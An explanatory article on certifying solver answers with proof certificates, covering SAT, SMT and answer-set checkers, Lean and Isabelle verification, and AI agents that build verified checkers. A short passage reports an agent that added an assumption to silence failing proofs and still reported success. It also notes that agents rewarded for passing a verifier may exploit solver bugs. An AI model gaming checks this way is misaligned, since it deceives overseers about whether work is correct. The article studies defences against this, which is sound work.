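The gap is much wider for the projective plane. The search relies on Carter's 1974 theorem, which implies that any plane of order ten must contain at least one of three patterns. The search above excludes one of them, and separate SAT searches exclude the other two. For one of those two, *Unsatisfiability Proofs for Weight 16 Codewords in Lam's Problem* (2020) reports about a terabyte of proofs. If Carter's theorem were wrong, every certificate would still be valid, but a plane with none of the three patterns could exist. Nobody has verified the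 scripts that generate the formulas either, so Bright and colleagues do not call their result a formal proof.

Symmetry breaking can leave another part of the argument unchecked. Heule and colleagues included the step that fixes 2520 in their DRAT proof, so the checker tested it. But if researchers build such a restriction into the formula from the start, the checker cannot test it.

*Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (Bright, Keita and Stevens, 2025) lists all the orthogonal pairs of Latin squares of order ten that have two additional regularities, called relations, and finds 91 that are essentially different. A Latin square of order ten is a ten-by-ten grid in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other produces every pair of symbols exactly once.

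Swapping the two squares usually gives essentially the same pair, so the formula can require the first square to come before the second in a kind of alphabetical order. The paper proves by hand that this and similar rules keep at least one version of every pair. But the search has five cases, and in case 2 the squares play different roles and cannot be swapped. Applying the rule there could discard genuine solutions. The solver would then produce a valid certificate for an incomplete list, and any sound checker would accept it. (Case 2 turned out to contain no pairs anyway.)

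The Latin squares search also needed small changes to the solver and the proof verifier. If a modified verifier accepts some added clauses without testing them, the reasons for those clauses must also be trusted, just like the hand-proved rules. This is still less to trust than a specially written search program, where a bug anywhere could make the program miss a solution.

### Importing certificates into Lean

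Lean is a programming language in which people can also state theorems and write proofs. A small program called the kernel checks the proofs. If the theorem, the formula and the certificate are all in Lean, Lean can check the connections between them.

Szeider's tool, lrat-catcher, runs a verified LRAT checker inside Lean. A successful run produces a theorem that the formula has no solution, and other Lean proofs can use that theorem. The theorem doesn't show that the formula correctly encodes the original problem.

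To close this gap, the user writes the encoding in Lean too, and proves that if the resulting formula has no solution, the mathematical claim is true. A mistake in the encoding then makes the proof fail. Symmetry-breaking clauses need their own certificate, made of RAT steps. Szeider carried out the whole process for several known results. One is that any group of 18 people includes four who all know each other or four who are all strangers to each other, while a group of 17 may not.

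The reader still has to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they care about, and to trust Lean itself. Here they have to trust more of Lean than usual. Its kernel would need too much memory to replay every step of a long certificate, so Lean runs the checker as an ordinary compiled program and records the result as an extra axiom. A bug in the compiler could therefore make Lean accept a false theorem. The extra axiom appears in the list of assumptions that Lean prints for each theorem, so readers can see which proofs depend on it.

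The tool can also read a certificate while the solver is still writing it. Szeider used this to import 174 terabytes of certificates for a geometry problem without storing any of them, but anyone who later doubts the result has no file to check and must run the solver again. In a test on a much smaller certificate, importing it took about 15 times as much processor time as checking it with the fastest verified checker that Szeider considered.

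### The fastest way to multiply matrices

The searches for Pythagorean triples and projective planes covered a finite number of cases. A claim that no faster algorithm exists covers infinitely many algorithms and inputs of every size, so no search through cases can settle it. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's AI proved such a claim about multiplying square matrices, which are grids of numbers.

The standard method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. In 1969, Volker Strassen found one that takes about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power that any method can reach, or get arbitrarily close to. Decades of work had lowered the best known upper bound on the exponent to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the exponent to be 2. On 2 October, OpenAI released a proof that it is at most 9/4, or 2.25. On 24 November, OpenAI released a proof that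 the exponent is exactly 9/4.

An explicit method is a witness for the October result. OpenAI's proof showed that methods with exponents close to 9/4 exist but did not construct any, as *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) explains before giving an explicit one. Shpilka (2026) gave another in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. The first of these methods repeatedly applies a fixed algebraic identity to smaller blocks of the matrices. Readers can check the identity by multiplying it out, but the operation count for matrices of every size still needs a short proof.

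The November result has no witness of this kind. Earlier work had shown only that any method needs at least a constant multiple of n² operations, which is consistent with an exponent of 2. Maier (2026) outlines the new argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The argument assumes that some algorithm has an exponent below 9/4. Repeated use of that algorithm could shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the networks would be smaller than another part of the proof allows, so no such algorithm exists.

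OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, with the theorem in a separate file that Maier found short and readable. The file defines an algorithm as a fixed sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, each counted as one step. The outputs must equal the entries of the product exactly, as algebraic expressions. The theorem is that the exponent for such algorithms equals 9/4 over every field, meaning every number system with the usual rules of arithmetic. It therefore covers both the positive and negative claims.

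The Lean theorem is narrower than the one in the 111-page manuscript. It doesn't cover algorithms that use division, which the manuscript allows, though Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields. The manuscript also gives a lower bound of n^(9/4)/2 on the number of multiplications and divisions needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices, for every n, which isn't in the Lean version either.

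The website Go Check Yourself rebuilt the Lean proof from its 257,771 lines of source and published the results on 5 December in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). Two separately written checkers accepted the proof, which has no gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The audit also found that the Lean version proves a step for which the manuscript relies on companion papers. A reader who trusts Lean can therefore skip the proof and check whether the short file defines algorithms and their cost correctly.

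*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) counts 372 results in the mathematics that OpenAI released in October, of which only 78 are counterexamples that a reader might check directly. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results, but as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Where there is no Lean proof, the argument itself may be wrong. According to Maier, OpenAI withdrew three such manuscripts that month because of a sign error.

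## SMT solvers: certificates for claims about arithmetic and data

A SAT formula contains only true/false variables, but questions about programs usually involve numbers, text, arrays and functions. An SMT solver accepts formulas that contain these directly. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", where a theory is the set of rules for one kind of data, such as whole numbers. Z3 and cvc5 (the successor to CVC4) are two of the most widely used SMT solvers.

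Suppose a program checks that 0 ≤ i ≤ n, then stores a value at position i in a block of n entries, numbered from 0 to n - 1. To look for an overflow, a verification tool uses an SMT solver to search for values that pass the check but fall outside the block, so that 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i ≥ n. The solver finds i = n. If the programmer corrects the check to 0 ≤ i < n, the formula becomes unsatisfiable, so this line cannot overflow.

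Many tools rely on such answers. Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, accepts a function if Z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query about it (Philipp, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, 2026). In a security analysis, the same answer can mean that no attack path exists or that no input violates a policy. The testing tool KLEE uses a solver to decide which paths through a program are possible (Sun, Yang and Zhou, *Once4All*, 2025). A wrong "unsatisfiable" could make Verus accept a faulty function or make KLEE skip a path that contains a bug.

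### What fuzzing found

Brummayer and Biere fuzzed SMT solvers in 2009. In *New SMT debugging tools available* (2009), a message to the SMT mailing list, Barrett wrote that they had found "an impressive number of bugs" and that many developers had already vowed to run the fuzzing tools before every new release. But *Detecting Critical Bugs in SMT Solvers Using Blackbox Mutational Fuzzing* (Mansur, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2020) reported 29 previously unknown critical bugs in seven mature solvers.

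Other campaigns focused on Z3 and on CVC4 or cvc5. *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers* (2020) describes a year of testing with OpFuzz, which swaps operators in existing formulas. For Once4All, Sun and colleagues had a language model write programs that generate pieces of formulas, then used those programs to produce about ten million tests. The most recent campaign, described in Maltsis and Winterer's *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026), lasted six months. Their fuzzer, Typos, uses a language model to label the parts of existing formulas so that it can replace each part with another of the same type.

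| Fuzzer | Confirmed bugs | Soundness bugs |
|---|---|---|
| OpFuzz, 2019–2020 | 819 in Z3 and CVC4 together | 157 in Z3, 27 in CVC4 |
| Once4All, 2025 | 25 in Z3, 18 in cvc5 | 3 in Z3, 1 in cvc5 |
| Typos, 2026 | 18 in Z3, 19 in cvc5 | no separate count |

A soundness bug in an SMT solver produces a wrong verdict, either "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". Fuzzers usually detect these bugs when two solvers give opposite verdicts. In the one soundness bug that Maltsis and Winterer describe, Z3 wrongly reported "satisfiable" for a problem that required two whole numbers whose product is 6.95232. As with SAT solvers, a false "satisfiable" is easier to catch than a false "unsatisfiable".

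The counts are a poor measure of how much the solvers have improved, because the campaigns differed in length and method. Most of the bugs that Sun and colleagues found were new, but three of the Z3 bugs were more than six years old. Fuzzing also leaves a lot of code untested. In a 24-hour comparison of seven fuzzers, none executed half the lines of either solver, partly because the default settings disable many features.

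### What a certificate has to justify

An SMT solver usually has a SAT solver inside it. Consider three conditions that x and y cannot satisfy together:

- x + y ≥ 3
- x ≤ 1
- y ≤ 1

The SAT solver treats each condition as a single true/false variable, here p, q and r. It does no arithmetic, so it sets all three to true without finding a conflict. The arithmetic part of the solver then detects that the conditions contradict each other and adds the clause "not-p or not-q or not-r". A clause like this, which holds because of the rules for the data, is called a theory lemma. With the lemma, the SAT solver can answer "unsatisfiable" and write a valid RUP or LRAT proof.

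That proof takes the lemma as given. If a bug in the arithmetic code produced a false lemma, a SAT checker would accept the proof anyway. The lemma therefore needs a certificate of its own, and for linear arithmetic there is a very simple one. First write the conditions so that they all point the same way:

- x + y ≥ 3
- -x ≥ -1
- -y ≥ -1

If we multiply each line by 1 and add the results, x and y cancel, leaving 0 on the left and 3 - 1 - 1 = 1 on the right. The sum is 0 ≥ 1, which is false, so no x and y satisfy all three conditions. The certificate is the list of multipliers 1, 1, 1.

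The multipliers depend on the problem. For the conditions x + 2y ≥ 7, x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 2, the multipliers 1, 1, 2 again give 0 ≥ 1. The solver may have to search for them, but the checker only confirms that none is negative, then multiplies and adds. Bad multipliers can't make it accept a false claim. With 1, 1, 1, the second problem gives y ≥ 3, which is not a contradiction in itself, so the checker rejects the certificate.

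This is a Farkas certificate, named after Gyula Farkas, who proved that suitable multipliers exist whenever a finite list of such inequalities has no solution in the real numbers. Whole numbers need an extra rule. For example, the conditions 2x ≥ 1 and 2x ≤ 1 have the solution x = 1/2, so no multipliers refute them. If x must be a whole number, the checker can divide by 2 and round, as in VeriPB, to get x ≥ 1 and x ≤ 0. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 1, which is false.

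Multiplying two variables takes a problem outside linear arithmetic. One of cvc5's rules for this case, with the numbers 3 and 4 filled in, is that xy ≤ 4x + 3y - 12 exactly when either x ≤ 3 and y ≥ 4, or x ≥ 3 and y ≤ 4. The inequality is (x - 3)(y - 4) ≤ 0 multiplied out, and a product is at most zero exactly when its factors don't have the same sign. In *Lean-SMT*, Mohamed, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) proved the rule as a theorem in Lean.

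Quantifiers, the phrases "for every" and "there exists", need a different kind of step. Suppose a formula requires that f(n) > n for every whole number n and that f(3) = 2. The solver has to pick a useful value for n, here 3, which gives f(3) > 3 and contradicts f(3) = 2. Finding the right value among infinitely many can be hard, but a checker only needs to substitute the value named in the certificate.

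Before any of this, the solver preprocesses the formula. It may simplify "if C then t else t" to t, for example, or introduce a name for an object that must exist if the formula is true. If such a step is wrong, the solver works on a different problem, and even a correct proof about that problem is no evidence about the original. Sun and colleagues found a bug of this general kind in cvc5's finite-field arithmetic, where a missing multiplication made the solver treat one equation as another. Philipp points out that an SMT certificate must justify the preprocessing, the theory lemmas and the quantifier instances as well as the SAT solver's reasoning.

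### Formats and checkers in use

DRAT has only two rules for adding clauses, RUP and RAT, while cvc5's own proof format has more than 660 rules for arithmetic, text, quantifiers and other subjects. Each checker therefore covers only some of what solvers do.

*Alethe* (2021) describes a proof format that several tools share. Its language is close to the solvers' standard input language, and its proofs cover quantifiers, linear arithmetic and uninterpreted functions (functions about which the solver knows only that equal inputs give equal outputs). The format allows both large and small steps. Large steps are easier for a solver to write, but like RUP proofs, they leave gaps that the checker has to fill.

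Carcara is the usual checker for Alethe proofs. *PICID* (2025) describes it as mature and widely used, but nobody has formally verified it. Philipp adds that Carcara skips some steps. For more assurance, users can translate Alethe proofs into Isabelle, or some of them into Coq (now called Rocq), and have the proof assistant check them.

The main checker for cvc5's proof format is Ethos, a C++ program. A user has to trust both Ethos, including its built-in code for arithmetic, and the file that defines the proof rules. Lean-SMT instead translates each step of a cvc5 proof into a Lean proof and has Lean's kernel check the result, so a translation error can only make the check fail. SMTCoq's developers proved their checker correct in Coq. It runs as an OCaml program that Coq generates from the verified version, so the user also has to trust that conversion.

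Mohamed and colleagues compared SMTCoq, Ethos and Lean-SMT on 24,817 unsatisfiable problems from the 2024 SMT competition, all of types that Lean-SMT supports. They allowed 20 minutes per problem for solving and checking together. SMTCoq checked proofs from the solver veriT, and the other two checked proofs from cvc5. Some cvc5 proofs contained holes, which are steps without a justification, and Ethos and Lean-SMT checked everything except those steps.

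| Solver and checker | Proofs produced | Proofs accepted | Accepted with no holes |
|---|---|---|---|
| cvc5 and Ethos | 21,541 | 21,196 | 18,018 |
| cvc5 and Lean-SMT | 21,595 | 15,271 | 14,099 |
| veriT and SMTCoq | 4,178 | 4,178 | 4,178 |

The last column matters most, because even one wrong step can go undetected in a hole. By that measure, a user would get a complete, checked proof for 73% of the problems with Ethos, 57% with Lean-SMT and 17% with SMTCoq. SMTCoq accepted no proofs for problems with quantifiers. On the other 11,804 problems, its share rises to 35%, compared with 41% for Lean-SMT and 58% for Ethos.

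SMTCoq was fast on the proofs it could check, but it can read proofs only from versions of veriT up to 2016. Any change to the proof format means proving the checker correct again, which can take a lot of work. Lean-SMT is easier to update because adding or changing a rule affects only that rule's translation. But it supports only about 200 of cvc5's rules, and in 2025 it did not yet cover text, floating-point numbers or bit-vectors. Bit-vectors represent a computer's fixed-size integers and are common in questions about real code.

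Even adding inequalities takes some care in Lean. Each one may use <, ≤ or =, so adding two of them has nine cases, and the result is strict if either inequality is. Covering every mix of whole and real numbers separately would take 36 theorems, so Mohamed and colleagues proved nine general theorems that apply to both kinds of number. For most problems, Lean-SMT took less than ten times as long as Ethos to check a proof.

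Lean-SMT can also connect a solver's answer to the statement the user wanted to prove. It starts from that statement in Lean, proves its own simplifications correct, and ends with a Lean proof of the original. This exposes mismatches between the solver's logic and Lean's. In the solver's logic, every type has at least one member, so whatever holds for every object holds for some object. Lean allows empty types, where that inference fails. Lean-SMT rejects any proof step that depends on a type having a member unless Lean can show that it has one.

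### Why the SMT competition does not require proofs

SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, did not require proofs in 2025 or 2026. The rules in SMT-COMP (2025) and in Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik's *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)* list the same five tracks, none of them for proofs. The SAT Competition still requires every entrant in its main track to supply proofs (SAT Competition, *Output Format*, 2026).

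In 2005, the SMT solver competition, SMT-COMP, offered recognition but no award to solvers that could produce proofs. It added an exhibition track for proofs in 2022, without a score or a fixed definition of a valid proof. SMT-COMP (2023) repeated the track as an experiment with no winners, and the organisers dropped it the following year.

Bobot, Bromberger and Jonáš (2024) gave three reasons in *19th International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2024)*. They had found no way to turn the track into a real competition without creating an unmanageable amount of work for themselves or the entrants. They also needed time to evaluate the data from the first two years, and their new computers would have forced them to limit the size of proofs.

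SMT probably differs from SAT here because its solvers use more kinds of reasoning. SAT solvers mostly learn clauses in the same way, which made RUP proofs easy to add. An SMT developer has to justify steps from many theories and from preprocessing. A rule like the SAT Competition's would also require the organisers to decide which steps a solver may leave unexplained. If they allowed none, many correct answers would score nothing, since even cvc5's proofs had unexplained steps in thousands of cases.

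### Comparing several solvers

Without proofs, the usual safeguard is to run several solvers and compare their answers. SMT-COMP does this in its track for unsatisfiable cores. A core is a subset of a formula's conditions that is unsatisfiable on its own, and solvers score more for smaller cores. To check a core, the organisers give it to solvers that made no errors in the relevant division of the main track. They accept it if more of these solvers answer "unsatisfiable" than "satisfiable".

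Comparing different solvers' answers is easy, works with any solver, and has exposed many bugs. If two solvers disagree, at least one is wrong, and checking the variable values given with the "satisfiable" answer often shows which.

Comparing solvers cannot expose an error when only one of them reaches an answer. If nobody knows the right answer, the rules that Winterer and colleagues set out count that solver's verdict as correct, as the SAT Competition's rules did in 2013. A single "unsatisfiable" answer is also enough to confirm a core if the other solvers run out of time. Problems that only one solver can answer in time are likely to be the hardest, and an independent check would be most useful there. Comparison also cannot expose errors in features that only one solver supports.

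Agreement between solvers is also weak evidence when they share code, and SMT-COMP allows entries that extend another team's solver. Separate teams may misread the same ambiguous rule in the input language. Comparing solvers also can't reveal that the verification tool translated the program wrongly, since every solver receives the same formula.

### A solver written entirely by an AI

In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6, write an SMT solver with no human-written code. They barely inspected the program themselves. The solver handles only quantifier-free formulas over equality and uninterpreted functions, and it uses an existing SAT solver, CaDiCaL. It solved 7,468 of the standard problems of this type, nearly as many as Z3 (7,500) and cvc5 (7,494).

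The first version did not handle "and" and "or". A later bug let the solver set the same term equal to both true and false, then answer "unsatisfiable" because of a contradiction that was not in the formula. The agent could fix such bugs once it had an example of a wrong answer. To find more examples, it wrote a random formula generator and a script that compared its solver's answers with those of an established solver.

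Janota and Olšák also asked the agent to make the solver write a Lean proof for each "unsatisfiable" answer, to serve as a certificate. With preprocessing on, Lean accepted 285 of 4,169 proofs, about 7%. In 2,244 cases, a Lean tool that fills in small steps could not complete the proof, and most of the other failures were timeouts. None of the proofs turned out to be wrong, but for the other 93% of answers, the evidence is mainly that the solver passed its tests.

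The agent was much better at solving problems than at proving its answers in Lean. In one family of problems, there is a chain of variables x1, x2, x3, and so on. For each neighbouring pair, either both equal some y or both equal some z, and the first and last variables must differ. This is impossible, since neighbours are equal in either case, but a standard solver may try every combination of choices, which doubles in number with each link. Given a short description of the difficulty, the agent invented a preprocessing step that finds what the two choices have in common and adds it to the formula. The solver could then solve these problems instantly, but the agent could not write valid proofs for them until Janota and Olšák wrote an example by hand.

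Even the 285 accepted proofs depend on some of the AI's code. The solver writes the formula's conditions into the Lean file as axioms, and Lean confirms that they lead to a contradiction. If the solver parses the formula incorrectly, Lean may accept a correct proof about a different formula, so a sceptic also has to compare the axioms with the original problem.

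## AI agents that build proof checkers for solvers they do not trust

Janota and Olšák's AI agent wrote a good solver but could not prove most of its "unsatisfiable" answers. In November 2026, Philipp described a project that instead uses established solvers, such as Z3, and has AI agents write the checkers for the solvers' certificates. The agents, mostly running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the specifications, code and proofs, including about 45,000 lines of Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust. A person reviewed only the specifications.

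Philipp calls this "zero trust", after the principle in network security that no device gets access just because of where it is on the network. A solver's answer counts only if a verified checker accepts its certificate. To be verified, the checker needs a soundness proof that Isabelle or Verus accepts.

Many systems that get AI to write correct software use a verifier such as Verus to decide whether the code is correct. But Verus depends on the solver Z3, so an agent rewarded for passing has a reason to find bugs in Z3. It may also find an easier way to pass. In an earlier project by Philipp using the language Ada/SPARK, an agent added an assumption to silence failing proof obligations and still reported success.

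### Frozen specifications and paired checkers

For each certificate format, the agents first write a specification in Isabelle that defines what the input means and what must be true whenever the checker accepts. The specification for SAT proofs is only 26 lines long. Other agents search the specification for counterexamples, and a person judges whether it expresses the right property. It is then frozen so that the agents that write the checker cannot make their task easier by changing it. If they find it unworkable, they can report the problem with evidence but cannot fix it themselves.

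The agents then write two checkers. Isabelle generates the first from definitions that the agents have proved sound. The second is a faster Rust program, which Verus verifies against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification. Different agents write the two checkers, using different data structures and proofs, so a false certificate would have to pass both. The exception is the format for bit-vectors and floating-point numbers, which has only an Isabelle checker.

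Verus used Z3 to verify the Rust checkers, which looks circular. Philipp therefore had the agents extend Z3 to write certificates and ran the finished checkers on every answer Z3 had given about the checkers' own code. The Isabelle checkers, which depend on neither Verus nor Z3, also had to accept these certificates.

Each program also comes with a list of everything that could still make its result wrong, such as a parser or an unproved assumption. A tool searches the code for unproved assumptions and reports an error if they don't match the list.

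### A certificate in eight steps

Suppose a formula has the conditions a = b, p(a) and not p(b). If a and b are users and p means "is an administrator", then the same user must both be an administrator and not be one. This is impossible, and Philipp shows the certificate that the extended Z3 writes for it. In the version below, N stands for "not p(b)" and E for "p(a) and p(b) are both true or both false".

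| Step | Clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = b | condition in the formula |
| 2 | p(a) | condition in the formula |
| 3 | N | condition in the formula |
| 4 | not-N or not-p(b) | meaning of "not" |
| 5 | not-p(b) | steps 3 and 4 |
| 6 | E or not-(a = b) | equal inputs give equal outputs |
| 7 | not-E or not-p(a) or p(b) | meaning of E |
| 8 | empty clause | steps 1, 2, 6, 7 and 5 |

The solver treats N as a single variable, so the proof needs step 4 to connect N to p(b). Step 6 is a theory lemma, and the certificate includes the reasoning from a = b to E so that the checker can confirm it. Step 8 works like a line of an LRAT proof. Steps 1 and 2 make a = b and p(a) true, step 6 then makes E true, and step 7 makes p(b) true, which contradicts step 5.

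The format also covers quantifiers and linear arithmetic, and uses Farkas certificates for the arithmetic. If Z3 cannot justify a step, it leaves a hole, and a certificate that depends on that step fails.

The checker also traces the proof backwards from the empty clause to find which steps were used to derive it, in this case all eight. Any assumption among them must be a condition in the user's formula. If one is not, the checker reports only that the listed assumptions contradict each other, and the answer does not count as certified.

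### Certificates for answer-set programs

Answer-set programming describes search problems with if-then rules. A solution, or answer set, is a set of facts that satisfies the rules, with every fact justified by them. Security researchers have used such programs to look for attacks on protocols, so "no answer set" can mean that no attack of a given length exists.

Certificates for these programs need a kind of step that SAT proofs lack. Alviano, Dodaro and colleagues (2019), in *Inconsistency Proofs for ASP*, give an example with eight rules:

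- a if b and d
- b if a and d
- a if c
- b if c and d
- c if not d
- d if not c
- e if c and not e
- e if not a and not e

The two rules for e allow no solution when c is true or a is false. In either case, if e is false, one of the rules makes it true, but if e is true, neither rule supports it, because both require e to be false. A solution therefore needs c to be false and a to be true. When c is false, d is true, and then only b can support a and only a can support b.

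In ordinary logic, making a, b and d true satisfies all eight rules. Answer-set programming doesn't allow facts to support each other in a circle, so the program has no answer set. To show this, the certificate includes a loop step for a and b, which adds a clause that a can be true only if a rule supports the loop from outside. Both outside rules need c, so the clause amounts to "not-a or c". The proof has 18 steps, and those that derive new clauses use a version of the RUP test.

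Alviano, Philipp and colleagues added this format to one solver for programs without certain advanced rules, and only sketched how to prove that a solution is optimal. The agents in the new project added certificates to clingo, a widely used solver. These certificates also cover optimality and weight rules, which apply when the conditions that hold have enough total weight. The certificates work with clingo's default settings, and writing them increases solving time by about 16%.

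People usually write rules with variables, such as "every pigeon sits in some hole", and a program called a grounder replaces them with separate rules for each pigeon. These certificates cover only the grounder's output, so they can't catch its mistakes. Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, call this a trust gap and have built a grounder that writes its own certificates, though for a different logical language. The original rules may still be wrong. In one of their examples, two pigeons each get their own hole although there is only one real hole, because the rules allow a pigeon to count as a hole.

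### What the checkers certified

Philipp tested the SMT checkers on 20 packages of Rust code. Verifying the code took 3,726 queries to Z3, and the checkers certified every answer. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710 of the certificates, and the single bit-vector checker accepted the other 16.

This success rate is weak evidence of how the format would perform on other people's code, because about 95% of the queries came from the three Rust checkers themselves. Nine of the other 17 packages came from an earlier tutorial by Philipp, and an agent wrote the remaining eight to explore Verus's features before the certificate format existed. Philipp acknowledges that the format covers the code it was built for and that the results do not estimate coverage elsewhere. Queries about text, for example, would not be certified.

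For answer-set programs, both checkers accepted 15,662 proofs from 16,015 runs of clingo on about 3,400 programs, with 100 combinations of settings. In 322 runs, clingo wrote no proof because the format didn't support the settings, and another 31 produced no valid proof. About 44% of the remaining answers were solutions, which are easy to check anyway. The others were negative. In 5,874 runs the answer was that no answer set exists, and in 2,987 that no better one exists. The agents had already run acceptance tests on the same families of programs during development, so this was not a fresh test either.

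Checking the Z3 answers, including a comparison with Verus's translation, took 1,345 seconds in total, slightly less than the 1,405 seconds the original Verus verification took. The ratio varied a lot between packages. Checking took about seven times as long as verification for the answer-set checker (545 seconds against 75), but little more than half as long for the SMT checker. All the measurements come from one laptop that was also doing other work.

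The Rust checker for LRAT proofs was as fast as lrat-trim, the fastest unverified checker in the comparison, and took 38% as long when it used eight threads. Each line of a RUP proof relies only on the formula and earlier lines, so the checker can test the lines in any order and divide them among threads. The proof is valid if every line passes.

### Wrong answers and faulty checkers

To find errors, the agents gave the same inputs to several programs and compared the results. They found solvers that wrongly answered "unsatisfiable" and checkers that accepted "proofs" that formulas with solutions had none.

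Three of the faulty programs check SAT proofs. Philipp gives a very small example for each:

- lrat-check, which comes with DRAT-trim, accepted the empty clause with no hints at all. The formula was "x1 or x2" and "not-x1 or x2", which is true whenever x2 is.
- lrat-trim misused a clause that is always true, "x1 or not-x1", as if it forced a value. It then accepted a proof that this clause and "not-x1" contradict each other.
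- DRAT-trim read the number -010 as octal, in which 10 means eight. It therefore saw a contradiction between "x8" and "not-x10".

Somebody had already reported the first error, and lrat-trim's development version already rejects the second example. The third is unlikely to affect normal use, because leading zeros serve no purpose in a solver's output. But any of these errors would let a dishonest prover get a false "unsatisfiable" accepted, even when the user insists on a certificate.

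With its default settings, the solver Z3 wrongly reported "unsatisfiable" for a problem about finite sets. The problem asked for a set B that contains 0, has only members from {0, 1, 2, 3}, and whose union with itself has four members. The answer is {0, 1, 2, 3}. GitHub's AI agent Copilot had fixed another error in the same part of the solver in July 2026. *Fix set.size soundness* (Bjorner, 2026) reports that Z3 had accepted that the union of {1} and {2} could have just one member.

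Clasp, the solver inside clingo, had a similar error. One program allowed b and c to be chosen freely and then required b. It had two answer sets, b alone and b with c, but clasp found none. In another program, the same error made clasp report a solution as optimal when a better one existed. Clingo's grounder avoids the pattern that triggers the error, so the error affects only programs written by hand or generated by other tools.

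Other solvers also label solutions optimal when they are not. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, a 2025 paper on certified optimisation, reports that proofs exposed nine such errors by the commercial solver Gurobi and four by Exact SCIP.

When certifying an optimality claim, it is easy to check that a solution works and neglect to check that no better one exists. In *The Refutation Gap*, Pandey (2026) had three separate checks for whether a circuit worked, but relied on a solver's unchecked answer that no smaller circuit existed. Pandey then added certificates for 121 of these answers and found no errors. DRAT-trim accepted proofs for 111 of them, and a simple counting argument settled the other 10.

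Philipp reported the new defects on 18 November. Within three days, clasp's maintainers had fixed theirs, and Z3's maintainers had closed all three reports, two with a fix.

### A valid proof of the wrong problem

In one case, a solver gave a wrong answer even though its proof was valid and the checker worked correctly. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes a small SMT solver that writes a proof for every "unsatisfiable" answer. Like other SMT solvers, it reads scripts that can add a condition and later withdraw it.

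Philipp reports a script that adds the constraint x = 1, withdraws it, adds x = 2 and asks for a solution. The correct answer is x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal and looked for a number equal to both 1 and 2. It answered "unsatisfiable" and supplied a valid proof that no such number exists, which the verified LRAT checker correctly accepted.

Shah and colleagues checked the proof of every "unsatisfiable" answer in their own evaluation, and all passed except one that ran out of time. But each proof starts from the clauses Sundance produced, so checking it cannot show whether Sundance converted the original problem into clauses correctly.

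The checker must therefore read the question from the user's own file and confirm that the proof starts from conditions in that file. Otherwise, a prover can supply a correct proof of a different claim. An AI code reviewer, for example, could submit a valid proof about last week's version of a program. Philipp's SMT checkers read the original script, including any withdrawals of conditions, so they would not certify an answer that depends on the withdrawn condition x = 1.

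Even a correctly bound certificate doesn't show that the file states the intended problem. *RPX* (2026) describes certificates for optimisation problems that AI agents have reformulated. These certificates prove how the reformulated version relates to the original formulation, but somebody still has to check that the original formulation matches the description in words.

Pandey ran into this problem with circuits for a cipher called CLEFIA. The program had built the cipher's matrices with the wrong structure, so every check would have compared the circuits with the wrong matrices. The error was discovered only because a standard method gave a circuit with 134 gates instead of the published 121.

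### A specification that failed four of six reviews

The same issue arises when Verus turns a program into queries, because Z3 may correctly answer a query that does not express what Verus was supposed to prove. Verus translates Rust into an intermediate language, AIR, and then AIR into queries for Z3. To check the second translation, the agents wrote a specification of what AIR programs mean and a validator that recomputes each query and compares it with the one Z3 received.

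The specification failed four of its six independent reviews, although the validator reported full success every time. Reviewers found flaws such as allowing false axioms and confusing certain names. In the fourth round, a reviewer constructed a complete false proof using a specially written name that the validator and the SMT checker read differently. The system reported the result as both validated and certified.

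The agents then made both programs read names the same way. They compared the programs on a million random inputs and a million altered ones, and found no disagreement.

Philipp considers this episode the strongest evidence for the design, because the agents' own tests had passed and only an independent reviewer found the flaw, by producing a counterexample. The failed reviews produced counterexamples that anyone can inspect, but the reviews that passed are weaker evidence because they are themselves negative answers without a certificate.

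### What remains trusted

Users still have to trust, among other things, Isabelle's kernel, several compilers, the first stages of Verus, the programs that read input files and the code that prints verdicts. Philipp knows of three bugs in the version of Verus used, and each can make Verus accept a false statement about an ordinary program. These bugs do not undermine the certified answers, because a checker that doesn't depend on Verus also accepted every certificate.

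No person has read the parsers, the programs that read input files. Most have a second version for comparison, but the bit-vector parser does not. When a reviewer deliberately introduced 18 errors into it, the agents' original tests missed 15. Three of the missed errors could have made the checker accept a false claim, including one that confused "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18 errors.

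In the project's own red-team test, the verified checkers held, but the surrounding tools that enforce the project's rules needed repair.

The specifications matter most, because no tool can prove that they express what people intend. A reviewer has to read about 2,500 lines of Isabelle and a similar amount in the Verus copies. Nobody has proved that the copies match the originals, although reviews and tests support this.

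Published standards can be wrong too. The standard for SMT solvers' input language has a misplaced parenthesis in its definition of one remainder operation. Its rule for one number conversion, taken literally, gives different results from Z3 on 12,867 inputs. The agents followed what they took to be the intended meaning in both cases, so users also have to trust those interpretations.

All the agents used models from one family, and almost all used the same model. Philipp calls two reviewers independent when they worked in separate sessions and could not see each other's output. Because their training is similar, they may still make the same mistakes, such as overlooking the same unusual case.

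Different software checks the proofs of the two checkers, so shared errors are less of a concern there than in the specifications, parsers and reviews, which have no such protection. Philipp suggests using a second model family for one member of each pair to make shared mistakes less likely.

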